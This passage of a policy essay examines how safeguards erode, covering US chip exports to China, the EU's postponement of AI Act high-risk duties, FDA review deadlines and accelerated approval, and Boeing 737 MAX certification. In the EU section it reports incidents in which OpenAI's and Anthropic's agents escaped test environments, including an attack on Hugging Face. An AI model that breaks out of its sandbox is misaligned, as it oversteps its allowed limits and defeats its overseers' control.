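No one had decided in advance what would justify selling China a chip like the H200. In July 2025, after the administration lifted its ban on the H20, Moolenaar proposed keeping the limit just ahead of the best chip China could make for itself in large numbers. He thought the H20 already exceeded that limit, and the H200 is stronger. Quantity also matters. Moolenaar cited an estimate that Huawei's manufacturing partner would produce 200,000 AI chips in 2025. The 879,000 chips approved in six months would be more than four times as many, and most would probably be better.

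The administration never showed that the facts met this test or any other. Moolenaar had asked for its evidence and analysis by mid-January. The rule came out by then, but it contains no assessment of what Chinese companies could already make. Trump made the decision himself, without a vote in Congress. Mast introduced a bill that would let Congress block such exports. Roll Call (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, endorsed a post saying the bill would constrain the president.

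The H200 decision is therefore a case of erosion, though a milder one than simple repeal. BIS replaced the presumption of denial with a cap, a supply test and laboratory checks, all of which it can enforce before a chip leaves the country, along with assurances about China that are mostly unenforceable. Better evidence about Huawei could still show that the decision was right.

The administration may have been right that the diffusion rule's worldwide licensing was too clumsy, but it dropped the rule before learning anything from its use. It then left the gap in South-East Asia open for 18 months before closing it with a stricter threshold.

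## The European Union's postponed duties for high-risk AI

The Trump administration loosened its chip controls without a vote in Congress, but the European Union had to pass a new law to postpone its conditions on AI, because they were written into a statute, the AI Act. The new law was proposed in November 2025 and came into force eight months later, on 27 July 2026, six days before the main duties were due to start.

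### What a company must do before it sells a high-risk system

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties start in stages. It treats two kinds of AI system as high-risk. The first is stand-alone systems with certain uses, which the National Law Review says include hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The second is AI that serves a safety purpose in a product that already needs a safety check, such as a medical device.

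A company that wants to sell software that ranks job applicants must first set up a process for finding and reducing risks, and train and test the software on data that meet quality criteria. It must write technical documentation showing that the software complies, and design the software so that a person can oversee it. Depending on the system, either the company or an outside organisation called a notified body then carries out a conformity assessment to check that the company has done all this. These requirements must be met before the software is sold, and the company must also monitor it afterwards.

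The Act states these duties in general terms. For example, it sets no numerical limit on bias in the data. Technical standards are supposed to supply such detail, and authorities presume that a company following an officially recognised standard complies with the law. But the standards were late. In November 2025, Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter* that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had announced exceptional measures to speed up their development.

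### From a readiness test to fixed dates

The duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for AI in products. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed delaying them as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) tied the new start to the readiness of standards or other support, such as Commission guidelines. Once the Commission confirmed that enough support was available, companies would have six months to comply for stand-alone systems and twelve for AI in products. Without that confirmation, the duties would still start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

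Under this plan, if the Commission had confirmed on 1 March 2027 that support was ready, the company with the hiring software would have had to comply by 1 September 2027. Parliament removed the readiness test on 26 March 2026, by 569 votes to 45 with 23 abstentions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*. Parliament instead fixed the deadlines at the Commission's two latest possible dates, which became law. The delay is therefore 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 for AI in products, even if the standards arrive early.

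Fixed dates let companies plan, and the Commission does not get to judge whether its own guidelines are good enough for the duties to take effect. But the final law lacks the proposal's written test linking a delay to the reason for it. Such tests have been rare among the conditions on AI so far.

Negotiators from Parliament and the member states' governments failed to agree on 29 April and reached a deal on 7 May after nine hours of talks, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. They were under time pressure because without a new law the old date would have applied, whether or not the standards were ready. They also changed much else in the proposal:

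| Subject | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in high-risk areas that the provider considers low-risk | No need to register them in the EU database | Registration stays, with less detail |
| Staff's understanding of AI | Governments and the Commission encourage it; companies lose their duty | Companies must support it but need not guarantee any level |
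| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | Six more months to comply | Four more months |
| AI in machinery | Stays under the AI Act's duties | Moves to machinery law, which the Commission must amend to give consistent protection by August 2028 |
| AI-generated intimate images without consent, and child sexual abuse material | No new ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |

AI Law Wiki attributes the change for machinery to lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz. The law also now limits safety functions to those the provider intends to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, which excludes AI meant for convenience or efficiency. A component still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people.

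### The reasons for delay and the case against it

The Commission justified the delay on the practical grounds that standards and guidance were missing and governments had been slow to appoint the authorities and notified bodies that would check compliance. It argued that starting on time would therefore raise costs and slow innovation. It estimated that the whole package would save businesses and public bodies between €297 million and €433 million, but the delay accounts for only part of that. The Commission also described the package as part of a wider programme to make Europe "simpler and faster" and more competitive. That programme would have created pressure for lighter rules even if the standards had been ready on time.

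Governments voted for a delay to solve a problem they had helped create. 72news.ru's *Страны Евросоюза сорвали сроки исполнения закона об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), citing Politico, reports that sixteen member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. Six, including Austria, Belgium and Hungary, still had not chosen one in November 2026. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to start formal proceedings against the governments that were late.

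The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment. It called the changes "technical in nature" and wrote that there were no alternatives it could meaningfully compare. The second claim is hard to accept, because Parliament chose an alternative, fixed dates, within months. Another alternative would have been to start on time with the duties that companies could meet without standards.

One objection to the delay is that the people the Act is meant to protect must wait. Duties that start in December 2027 will not help a job applicant whom faulty software rejects earlier that year. For some systems, the wait may be much longer than 16 months. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final text of the Omnibus, confirms a grace period for any type of system already on sale when the duties start. If the company sells its first copy of the hiring software to a private employer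 in November 2027, it can still sell that software in 2029 without meeting the new duties, unless it significantly changes the design. Under the original date, it would have had to sell the first copy before August 2026 to qualify.

The delay therefore exempts systems that reach the market during the extra 16 months, so companies benefit from launching before the duties start. The 2024 Act already included the grace period, which gave established products time to adapt. Companies that keep improving their software will lose the exemption fairly soon, but a company with a finished product now has a reason to leave it unchanged.

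### Could anyone have met the duties?

The difficulty of complying by August 2026 only partly excuses the delay. The duties come from the Act itself, and following a standard is only one way to satisfy them. A well-organised company could have documented its software, looked for risks and trained someone to oversee it by then. But it couldn't have obtained an outside assessment if governments had not designated a suitable notified body. It would also have had to guess how strictly authorities would read the Act's general wording, and might have had to redo its work when the standards came out. Small companies would have found this hardest.

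The delay was sensible for outside assessments and for duties that depend heavily on technical detail. It was harder to justify for basic documentation and human oversight, but lawmakers postponed everything together. Late standards are evidence that the duties are hard to meet, not that they are unnecessary. For the duties that companies could have met, the delay is a mild erosion, because most of the requirements survived and have a start date set in law.

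Whether the new dates hold depends partly on whether people expect them to, as in Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example. Companies and governments that prepared little for August 2026 have had their deadline moved. If they expect the same in December 2027, they may again be unprepared, and a second delay would then look as reasonable as the first. Under the Omnibus, the Commission should have support ready in good time, but the law sets no consequence if it fails to.

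The Commission appears to be preparing for these duties. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission published a draft template in November for assessing how certain high-risk systems affect people's rights, more than a year before anyone has to use it. The Commission must also publish guidelines by August 2027 on how the Act fits with product safety law.

### What stayed on schedule

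The law firm Steptoe notes that the Omnibus did not postpone the duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These duties had applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, as planned. The Commission can now fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, 3% would be €300 million, far above California's maximum for a violation of SB 53.

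The Commission can also evaluate models and demand that providers reduce risks. In September, after the summer's incidents with AI agents, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). Its capacity to do so is less certain. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

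So far the Commission has mainly asked these providers for information. Its AI Office, which supervises them, sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered how companies use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor models after release.

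On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe and what the companies had changed since. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press.

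Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* described the Commission's inquiries in October as an investigation. By mid-October the Commission had not found any breach or imposed any penalty, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. In November, Virkkunen said more cautiously that the first steps are always requests for information and that investigations are also possible.

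It may struggle to do so over these incidents. The Act generally exempts testing before a model goes on sale, and some legal experts think this exemption covers the attack on Hugging Face. A Commission official told reporters that the Act applies once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. If the Commission acts on this reading, a court may have to rule on it.

Some campaigners want the Commission to go further. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them.

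The new ban in the Omnibus also started on time, on 2 December 2026. It prohibits selling or using AI systems in the EU to create child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers general image tools that predictably produce such material if their providers have not taken reasonable precautions. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. On the first day, the Commission used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps.

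The Commission's guidelines on the ban were still a draft that day and open for comment until January. Missing guidance was one of lawmakers' reasons for postponing the high-risk duties, but they still brought in the ban within about four months. The comparison is not exact, because a ban is simpler to follow than requirements for data and documentation, but it suggests that lawmakers will accept some uncertainty for companies when they consider the harm urgent enough.

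### A delay that left a record

The Commission had to publish a proposal with its reasons before the high-risk duties could be postponed, whereas a president can revoke an order with a signature and a developer's board can rewrite its framework in private. The EU's data-protection authorities delivered a joint opinion on 20 January 2026, two months before Parliament voted. Parliament then published its amendments beside the Commission's wording in *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The day after the deal in May, the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a 228-page negotiating document, set out the proposal, both sides' positions and the draft agreement in parallel columns.

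Anyone can therefore see that the readiness test disappeared and registration survived. Zhu found that readers of developers' frameworks often can't trace changes like these. The process also gave people who disliked parts of the package time to change them, and lawmakers used it to tighten some rules and loosen others. The record has less on why negotiators made particular trades during those nine hours in May. Since the Commission carried out no impact assessment, it is easier to find out what the package might save companies than how the delay might harm the people the duties protect.

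## Fast approval of medicines in the United States

The European Union has postponed its high-risk duties only once, and nobody yet knows what harm the delay will do. The United States began approving medicines faster on less evidence in 1992, so researchers have had time to measure the results. A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until it has convinced the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. Critics had complained since the 1970s that the FDA took too long to decide. In response, Congress set deadlines for the FDA's reviews in 1992, and the FDA created accelerated approval the same year. Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease early but requires it to then run a trial to confirm that the drug helps patients.

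### Deadlines in exchange for fees

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees that the FDA spends on staff, and the FDA aims to review at least 90% of applications by a set deadline. The deadline for standard drugs was 12 months at first and has been 10 months since 1997. The deadline is six months for "priority" drugs, which are expected to improve significantly on existing treatments. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

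The FDA could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees if it misses too many deadlines for deciding applications, though no law forces it to decide any particular one on time. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) points out that a missed deadline is obvious at once, whereas a poor decision may take years to come to light, if it ever does.

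The deadlines shifted the timing of the FDA's decisions. A priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in its sixth month as in its fourth, and about twelve times as likely as in its eighth. Before 1992, approvals in the sixth month had been unusually rare. Deadlines are meant to cause some bunching, but it becomes a problem if reviewers who are short of time approve drugs that they would otherwise have examined further.

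### Did the rush make drugs less safe?

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn tested this in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in March 2008. They took new drugs that the FDA had approved since the deadlines began and compared what happened on the market to those approved in the two months before a deadline with what happened to the rest.

The results are odds ratios. The odds of a problem are the chance that it occurs divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio of 2 means the odds are twice as high in one group as in the other. For the drugs approved just before a deadline, the odds ratio was 5.5 for withdrawal on safety grounds and 4.4 for a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. It was 3.3 for the manufacturer discontinuing a form of the drug, such as one strength of tablet.

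The FDA said it could not reproduce these figures. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of the FDA's drug centre, added that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, the study compared ordinary approvals with a small and possibly unusual group of drugs approved at other times.

Carpenter accepted some of the FDA's corrections but replied that the agency's own records also contained errors. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the revised result. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15% later had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of other drugs, an odds ratio of about 3.4. Because 15% of 88 is only about 13 drugs, reclassifying a few of them could change the finding a good deal.

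Carpenter and three other co-authors returned to the question in 2012 with 337 drugs. They found odds ratios of 3.27 for black-box warnings and 6.92 for safety withdrawals. They also found more safety alerts, but the result for discontinued forms was too weak to rule out chance. The standard errors in the paper imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals, so the data support a link but give only a rough idea of its size.

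This evidence does not prove that deadlines made drugs less safe, because drugs were not assigned approval dates at random. Reviewers may approve straightforward drugs early and need all the available time for difficult ones. Drugs approved near the deadline would then have more problems even if nobody had rushed. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for this by matching drugs on features such as novelty and priority status. The link between approval near the deadline and safety problems remained in many of their comparisons, but they could match only on features they could observe.

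Some evidence counts against the innocent explanation. The most difficult drugs should often run past the deadline, and those drugs were in the comparison group, where they should have raised the rate of safety problems. However, they may have become safer if the company used the extra months to answer the FDA's questions. Nicholas Downing and colleagues, whose results appear in PCOM Library's *Hot Topics*, followed 222 new medicines and found 1.9 times the rate of safety events among those approved near a deadline, but fewer events among those with the shortest reviews. Quick reviews therefore aren't necessarily careless, though the quickest may have been of the easiest drugs.

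Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied deadlines unrelated to fees. Drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays, as officials finish pending applications. Drugs approved at these times later had more adverse effects, including more deaths. Because a holiday can't make a drug dangerous, this is better evidence of rushing than the American deadlines alone, although officials still choose which applications to finish.

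If rushing does harm, the harm probably comes at the end of a review, when officials settle the warnings on the label and consult outside advisers. FDA staff told government inspectors in 2003 that they rushed to finish labels. Carpenter and colleagues found that the FDA was less likely to consult an advisory committee on a drug once it had deadlines to meet. The evidence that it consulted least just before a deadline is weaker, because the effect was statistically significant in only one of their two models.

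The deadlines did not change the legal standard for approving a drug. If Carpenter is right, reviewers applied the same standard less carefully, and nobody could find that weakening by comparing two versions of a rule. Researchers needed 16 years and records of patient outcomes to detect it, and the FDA still disputed the result. Carpenter and colleagues say the deadlines may have had a net benefit even so, and their data do not cover the patients who got a good drug sooner.

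### Approval first, proof later

A trial that measures how long patients live can take years. Accelerated approval lets a company rely on a surrogate, a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. For cancer drugs, the surrogate is often the share of patients whose tumours shrink. But a drug can shrink tumours without helping patients live longer, for instance because the cancer soon returns or side effects cancel out the gain. The FDA can require the company to run a confirmatory trial after approval, on an agreed timetable, and can withdraw the approval if the trial fails.

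The confirmatory trial is a condition subsequent, meaning that it applies after approval. Unlike most of the conditions on AI, it has a criterion, written in advance, for when it will be lifted. If the trial verifies the drug's benefit, the FDA converts the accelerated approval into a regular one, and the company's obligation ends.

The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, checked in 2022 whether companies were running these trials on time. HHS OIG's *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers all 278 applications that the FDA's drug centre approved in this way from 1992 to 2021:

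| | Applications |
|---|---|
| Accelerated approvals | 278 |
| Confirmatory trials unfinished | 104 |
| At least one unfinished trial past its original completion date | 35 |
| Unfinished trials more than 5 and up to nearly 12 years late | 4 |

Of the 104 applications with unfinished trials, 69 were still within their original dates. But these figures exclude finished trials, even those that finished years late. Medicare and Medicaid, the two big public health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the 18 drugs with overdue trials. Some of those drugs may turn out to work, in which case the money spent on them was not wasted.

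Common honest reasons for finishing trials late, according to Medical Economics, include a change in the standard treatment, which can make a trial's design out of date, and the sale of the drug to another company. But a company also has little to gain from hurrying, because it is already selling the drug and the trial can only confirm its sales claims or lead to the drug's withdrawal. Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, whose study of late trials HCPLive describes, wrote that manufacturers "face few consequences for delays".

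### When the FDA made approvals permanent

Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, checked whether the trials showed that the drugs helped patients live longer or improved their quality of life. They looked at 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017, all more than five years old. The FDA had converted 63% of them to regular approval, 22% had left the market, and 15% were still unresolved after a median of 6.3 years, according to HealthDay's *AACR*. Only 43% had shown either benefit.

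The FDA made 29 of the 46 approvals permanent, but only 20 of the 46 were backed by evidence that patients lived longer or better. At least nine therefore became permanent without such evidence. The true number may be higher, because seven confirmatory trials were still running and Liu and colleagues used whatever published data they could find for those drugs. According to OncLive, they thought this might have overstated the benefit.

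Liu and colleagues also looked at the evidence behind all 48 conversions of cancer drugs approved from 2013 to 2023. The FDA based 19 on longer survival, 21 on progression-free survival (the time a patient lives before the cancer grows or spreads), and seven on how many patients' tumours responded, usually together with how long the response lasted. It granted the remaining conversion although the confirmatory trial had failed.

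Whether this is erosion depends on what counts as a benefit. The FDA accepts progression-free survival as sufficient evidence for regular approval in some cancers, and many patients would value a year without a growing tumour even if they did not live longer. But companies typically use surrogates like response rates to get accelerated approval in the first place. When the FDA accepts response rates again as confirmation, it lifts the condition on evidence much like what it already had. The criterion was written in advance, but its key term, "clinical benefit", was loose enough for the FDA to decide afterwards what would satisfy it.

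### What earlier access is worth

Many more people would have died under the strictest possible system. When the FDA created accelerated approval, AIDS was killing tens of thousands of Americans a year, and patients had campaigned for drugs they would not live to see fully tested. Cancer patients have benefited too. In May 2001 the FDA gave accelerated approval to imatinib (Gleevec) based on blood and bone-marrow tests in people with a form of leukaemia. In a later trial, more than 80% of the newly diagnosed patients who started on it were alive after ten years.

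Fast reviews also tend to go to better drugs. *Special FDA designations for drug development* cites research that measured gains in quality-adjusted life years, where 1 is a year in full health. The median gain was 0.175, or about 64 days, for drugs with priority review and 0.007, or about two and a half days, for standard drugs. Another study it cites found that priority drugs were twice as likely to need a change to their labels after approval. A patient with a fatal disease might reasonably accept that higher chance of a later label change in return for the larger expected gain.

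Carpenter and colleagues quote an AIDS activist who helped to speed up the FDA but later stopped thinking the exchange was a good one. He concluded, "We have arrived in hell", and said that activists and regulators had put toxic drugs on the market without rigorous evidence that they worked.

These gains justify early approval, but they give no reason to let companies finish confirmatory trials late. Suppose a trial should take three years. Approving the drug at the start lets patients take it three years sooner, which is good for them if it works and bad if it doesn't. Now suppose the trial takes nine years. If the drug works, patients gain nothing from the six extra years, because they could already get it. If it doesn't, they take a useless or harmful drug for six more years.

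### Makena, 2011 to 2023

Makena was a weekly injection meant to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one premature baby. In its first trial, of 463 women, just over a third of those who received the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with more than half of the others. Birth before 37 weeks was a surrogate for death and serious illness in babies, the outcomes that mattered to parents. The trial was too small to show whether the drug reduced either.

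| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2009 | The confirmatory trial starts to enrol women |
| February 2011 | The FDA grants accelerated approval |
| March 2019 | The manufacturer, AMAG, announces that the confirmatory trial has failed |
| October 2019 | The FDA's outside advisers vote 9 to 7 for withdrawal |
| October 2020 | The FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawal, and the company asks for a hearing |
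| October 2022 | After a three-day hearing, advisers vote 14 to 1 for withdrawal |
| April 2023 | The FDA's commissioner and chief scientist withdraw the drug |

The confirmatory trial enrolled about 1,700 women. Roughly 11% gave birth before 35 weeks whether they received Makena or a placebo, and 5% to 6% of the babies in each group died or had serious complications.

Makena was on the market for about 12 years, and the trial took the first eight to finish, partly because the drug had been approved early. Once American doctors could prescribe it, few of their patients wanted to join a trial with a one-in-three chance of getting a placebo, so the company had to find about three-quarters of its participants abroad, mostly in Russia and Ukraine.

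The other four years passed between the failed trial and the withdrawal. The company argued that the foreign participants had been at lower risk than the American women in the first trial, so the drug might still work for those who needed it most. The FDA's drug centre answered that it could find no group of women who clearly benefited. But the drug was the only approved treatment, and the narrow vote of 2019 shows that experts disagreed about whether to withdraw it.

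The procedure took up most of the four years. If the company objected, the drug centre could not simply withdraw Makena. It had to propose the withdrawal, and the company could demand a formal public hearing. The hearing took place two years after the proposal, and the decision came almost six months later. Makena stayed on sale throughout, so the company had good reason to use each step the law allowed. An unproven drug could remain on the market this long even if everyone at the FDA followed the rules.

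### The repair of December 2022

Congress changed the rules a few weeks after the hearing, in a spending law signed on 29 December 2022. The law made three main changes:

1. The FDA may require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval.
2. Companies must report on the trial's progress every six months.
3. To withdraw a drug, the FDA no longer has to hold a formal hearing. It must give the company its reasons, a chance to appeal in writing and a meeting with the commissioner or a deputy, and must invite public comment.

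The first change moves part of a condition from after approval to before it. The FDA had already recommended that companies start confirmatory trials early, but the recommendation was not binding. Trade publication Pink Sheet reports FDA data showing that cancer drugs moved to regular approval nearly two years sooner if the confirmatory trial was already under way at the time of accelerated approval. Some of that difference is probably due to funding, since well-funded companies are more likely to start early and to finish on time. Richard Pazdur, then head of the FDA's cancer centre, was most worried about underfunded companies that wanted to "get their foot in the door" with a very small trial.

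The FDA has used this power. In March 2024 the drug company Regeneron announced that the FDA had declined to approve odronextamab, its drug for two kinds of lymphoma. According to Regeneron, the only obstacle was enrolment in the confirmatory trials, and the FDA had raised no objection to the drug's safety or effectiveness. This is a demanding way to apply the law, and it presumably made some patients wait longer for a useful drug. But it also gave the company a strong reason to enrol patients quickly, which approval would have removed.

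Withdrawal has become faster too, at least in the first case under the new procedure. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Pepaxto, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, in February 2021. Within months, its confirmatory trial suggested that patients taking it might be dying sooner. The FDA gave formal notice in July 2023 and withdrew approval in February 2024, over the company's objections. This took seven months, compared with 30 for Makena from proposal to decision. But Pepaxto was an easier case. Its manufacturer had stopped selling it in the United States in 2021, so neither patients nor revenue depended on the outcome.

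Withdrawals had also increased before the law changed. By HHS OIG's count, 13% of all accelerated approvals since 1992 had ended in withdrawal, and half of those withdrawals came after January 2021. The FDA was under heavy criticism by then, above all for approving the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in June 2021. Public attention may have led to some of the withdrawals before the new law made them easier.

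The law would have helped less with Makena's first eight years than with its last four. The FDA approved the drug more than a year after its confirmatory trial began enrolling patients, yet the trial did not produce a result until 2019. Requiring a trial to have started does little if approval then makes patients unwilling to join it. A better test might be how many patients have enrolled, which is roughly what the FDA seems to have asked of Regeneron.

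The FDA also has considerable discretion because it "may" require confirmatory trials to start early, so it can waive the requirement for a drug it wants to approve. In a later review of 24 accelerated approvals, HHS OIG had concerns about three, which the FDA had granted despite doubts among its reviewers or advisers. Two of those drugs have since left the market, and the third's confirmatory trial is late. BioCentury's *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals* (2025) notes that the inspectors found no malfeasance or systemic problems. The inspectors asked the FDA to specify which applications must go to its internal council on accelerated approval, and the FDA refused.

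### Reviews in one or two months

In June 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher programme, which aimed to review chosen drugs in one or two months instead of 10 to 12. Companies would submit parts of their applications early and talk to reviewers more often, and a council of senior officials would discuss each drug in a single meeting.

A drug could qualify by meeting a large unmet medical need or being an innovative treatment, but also if the company made it affordable or manufactured it in the United States. Lower prices and domestic manufacturing may be worthwhile aims, but they don't reduce the time needed to check a drug, so the FDA was offering shorter reviews as a reward for something other than better evidence. McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, notes concerns that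 companies received preferential treatment for meeting President Trump's demands, such as lower prices. After Trump signed an order on psychedelic drugs in April 2026, the FDA gave vouchers to three companies developing psilocybin or a related treatment.

The programme sped up the review of some valuable drugs. BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA's New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* (2026) describes a combination for multiple myeloma that cut the risk of death by 54% in a large trial. After a result like that, a long review mainly keeps patients waiting. The FDA approved two cancer drugs 44 and 55 days after the companies filed, according to Mondaq's *FDA Announces Public Hearing And Opportunity To Comment* (2026). It also rejected a drug with a voucher, so a voucher did not guarantee approval.

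The legal standard for approval stayed the same, as it had under the 1992 deadlines. Critics doubted that officials could apply it properly in so little time. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. It was also unclear who made the decisions. McGovern writes that the FDA's specialist centres kept the final say, but Representative Jake Auchincloss complained that the agency's political leaders were making the decisions almost entirely by themselves.

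Makary resigned in May 2026, and by November the FDA had issued no new vouchers. It had awarded 22 in total and approved 12 of the drugs. Reuters reported on 12 November that the agency had shelved the programme. The health department denied this and said it was refining the rules after a public hearing in June. According to McGovern, career scientists are again setting the timetable for the nine drugs still under review.

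Makary had created the programme without a new law, so a company that planned around a two-month review was relying on him to stay in his job. Mondaq's *Will The CNPV Program See Its First Birthday?* (2026) suggests that companies recognised this risk. They were paying large sums for an older kind of voucher that promises a smaller gain in speed but is written into law by Congress. Kydland and Prescott's point about promises also applies to a promise of speed, which is worth little if the next official can drop it.

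It is too early to say whether the short reviews missed anything. In Downing's study, half of the medicines that had safety problems first showed them more than 4.2 years after approval. At that pace, the typical first warning about a medicine approved in early 2026 would come in 2030.

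## Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX is unusually well documented. The records show what happened inside a single review, which studies comparing hundreds of medicines reveal little about. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new airliner's design is safe before airlines may fly it, and it certified the MAX in March 2017. Within about two years, two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. Congressional investigators then collected some 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others.

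Their conclusions are in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Its tone is prosecutorial, but many of its findings rest on Boeing's own emails and presentations.

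### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The FAA delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers. It authorises selected Boeing employees to check on its behalf whether the company's designs meet FAA requirements. These representatives know the aircraft better than most outsiders could, and the FAA would need far more engineers to replace them. But Boeing pays them, and they work alongside colleagues with deadlines to meet. Staff at an AI developer who apply the company's safety framework to its own models are in a similar position, except that Boeing's representatives also owe a formal duty to the FAA, which can take back the work it delegates.

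In 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed its representatives. Of those who answered, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House committee also documented four instances in the MAX programme in which representatives failed to act in the FAA's interests, in most cases by withholding important information from it. Some of these failures broke no rule, so stricter enforcement of existing rules would not have prevented them all.

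FAA managers also sometimes overruled their own experts and sided with Boeing, for example over lightning protection on the 787. In an FAA survey drafted in 2020, 49% of the safety staff who responded believed that the agency would not address safety concerns.

### Why Boeing was in a hurry

Boeing's European rival, Airbus, was selling a new fuel-efficient airliner, the A320neo. Boeing responded by updating the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room to mark the programme's milestones, and the general manager called the clock an "excitement generator".

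Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training. If the FAA judged the MAX similar enough to the previous 737, pilots could switch to it after a short course on a computer. In December 2011 Boeing agreed to cut the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the FAA's decision was worth between $200 million and $391 million to Boeing on this contract alone.

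The FAA provisionally approved computer training only in August 2016. By then, Boeing had been telling customers for years that their pilots would not need a simulator. This made an unfavorable decision more disruptive before the FAA had decided, as happens when an AI developer's customers build products around an unreleased model. Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 wrote in 2015 that a simulator requirement would be "unrecoverable" for some customers, because there were too few simulators.

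The training goal also affected the design. In 2013 an engineer proposed a computed airspeed reading that pilots could compare with the measured one, as on the 787. Managers rejected it because of its cost and because it might have led the FAA to require simulator training.

### How MCAS got through certification

The MAX's engines were larger than its predecessor's and mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. Two sensors on the outside of the aircraft measured the angle at which it met the air, but MCAS used only one at a time. If the angle was too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down. If the sensor in use wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight, and could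 do so again after the pilots had corrected it.

| Date | Event | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot takes more than 10 seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation and calls the result "catastrophic" | Boeing repeats the finding in at least six internal documents but has no record of giving them to the FAA |
| June 2013 | Boeing employees plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, since a "new function" might mean more certification work and training | One of the FAA's representatives at Boeing agrees to the plan |
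| December 2015 | A representative asks whether the failure of one sensor could set off MCAS | Boeing delivers the aircraft with MCAS still relying on one sensor |
| 30 March 2016 | Managers approve a redesign that lets MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speed | Boeing does not repeat its analysis of what happens if MCAS fails |
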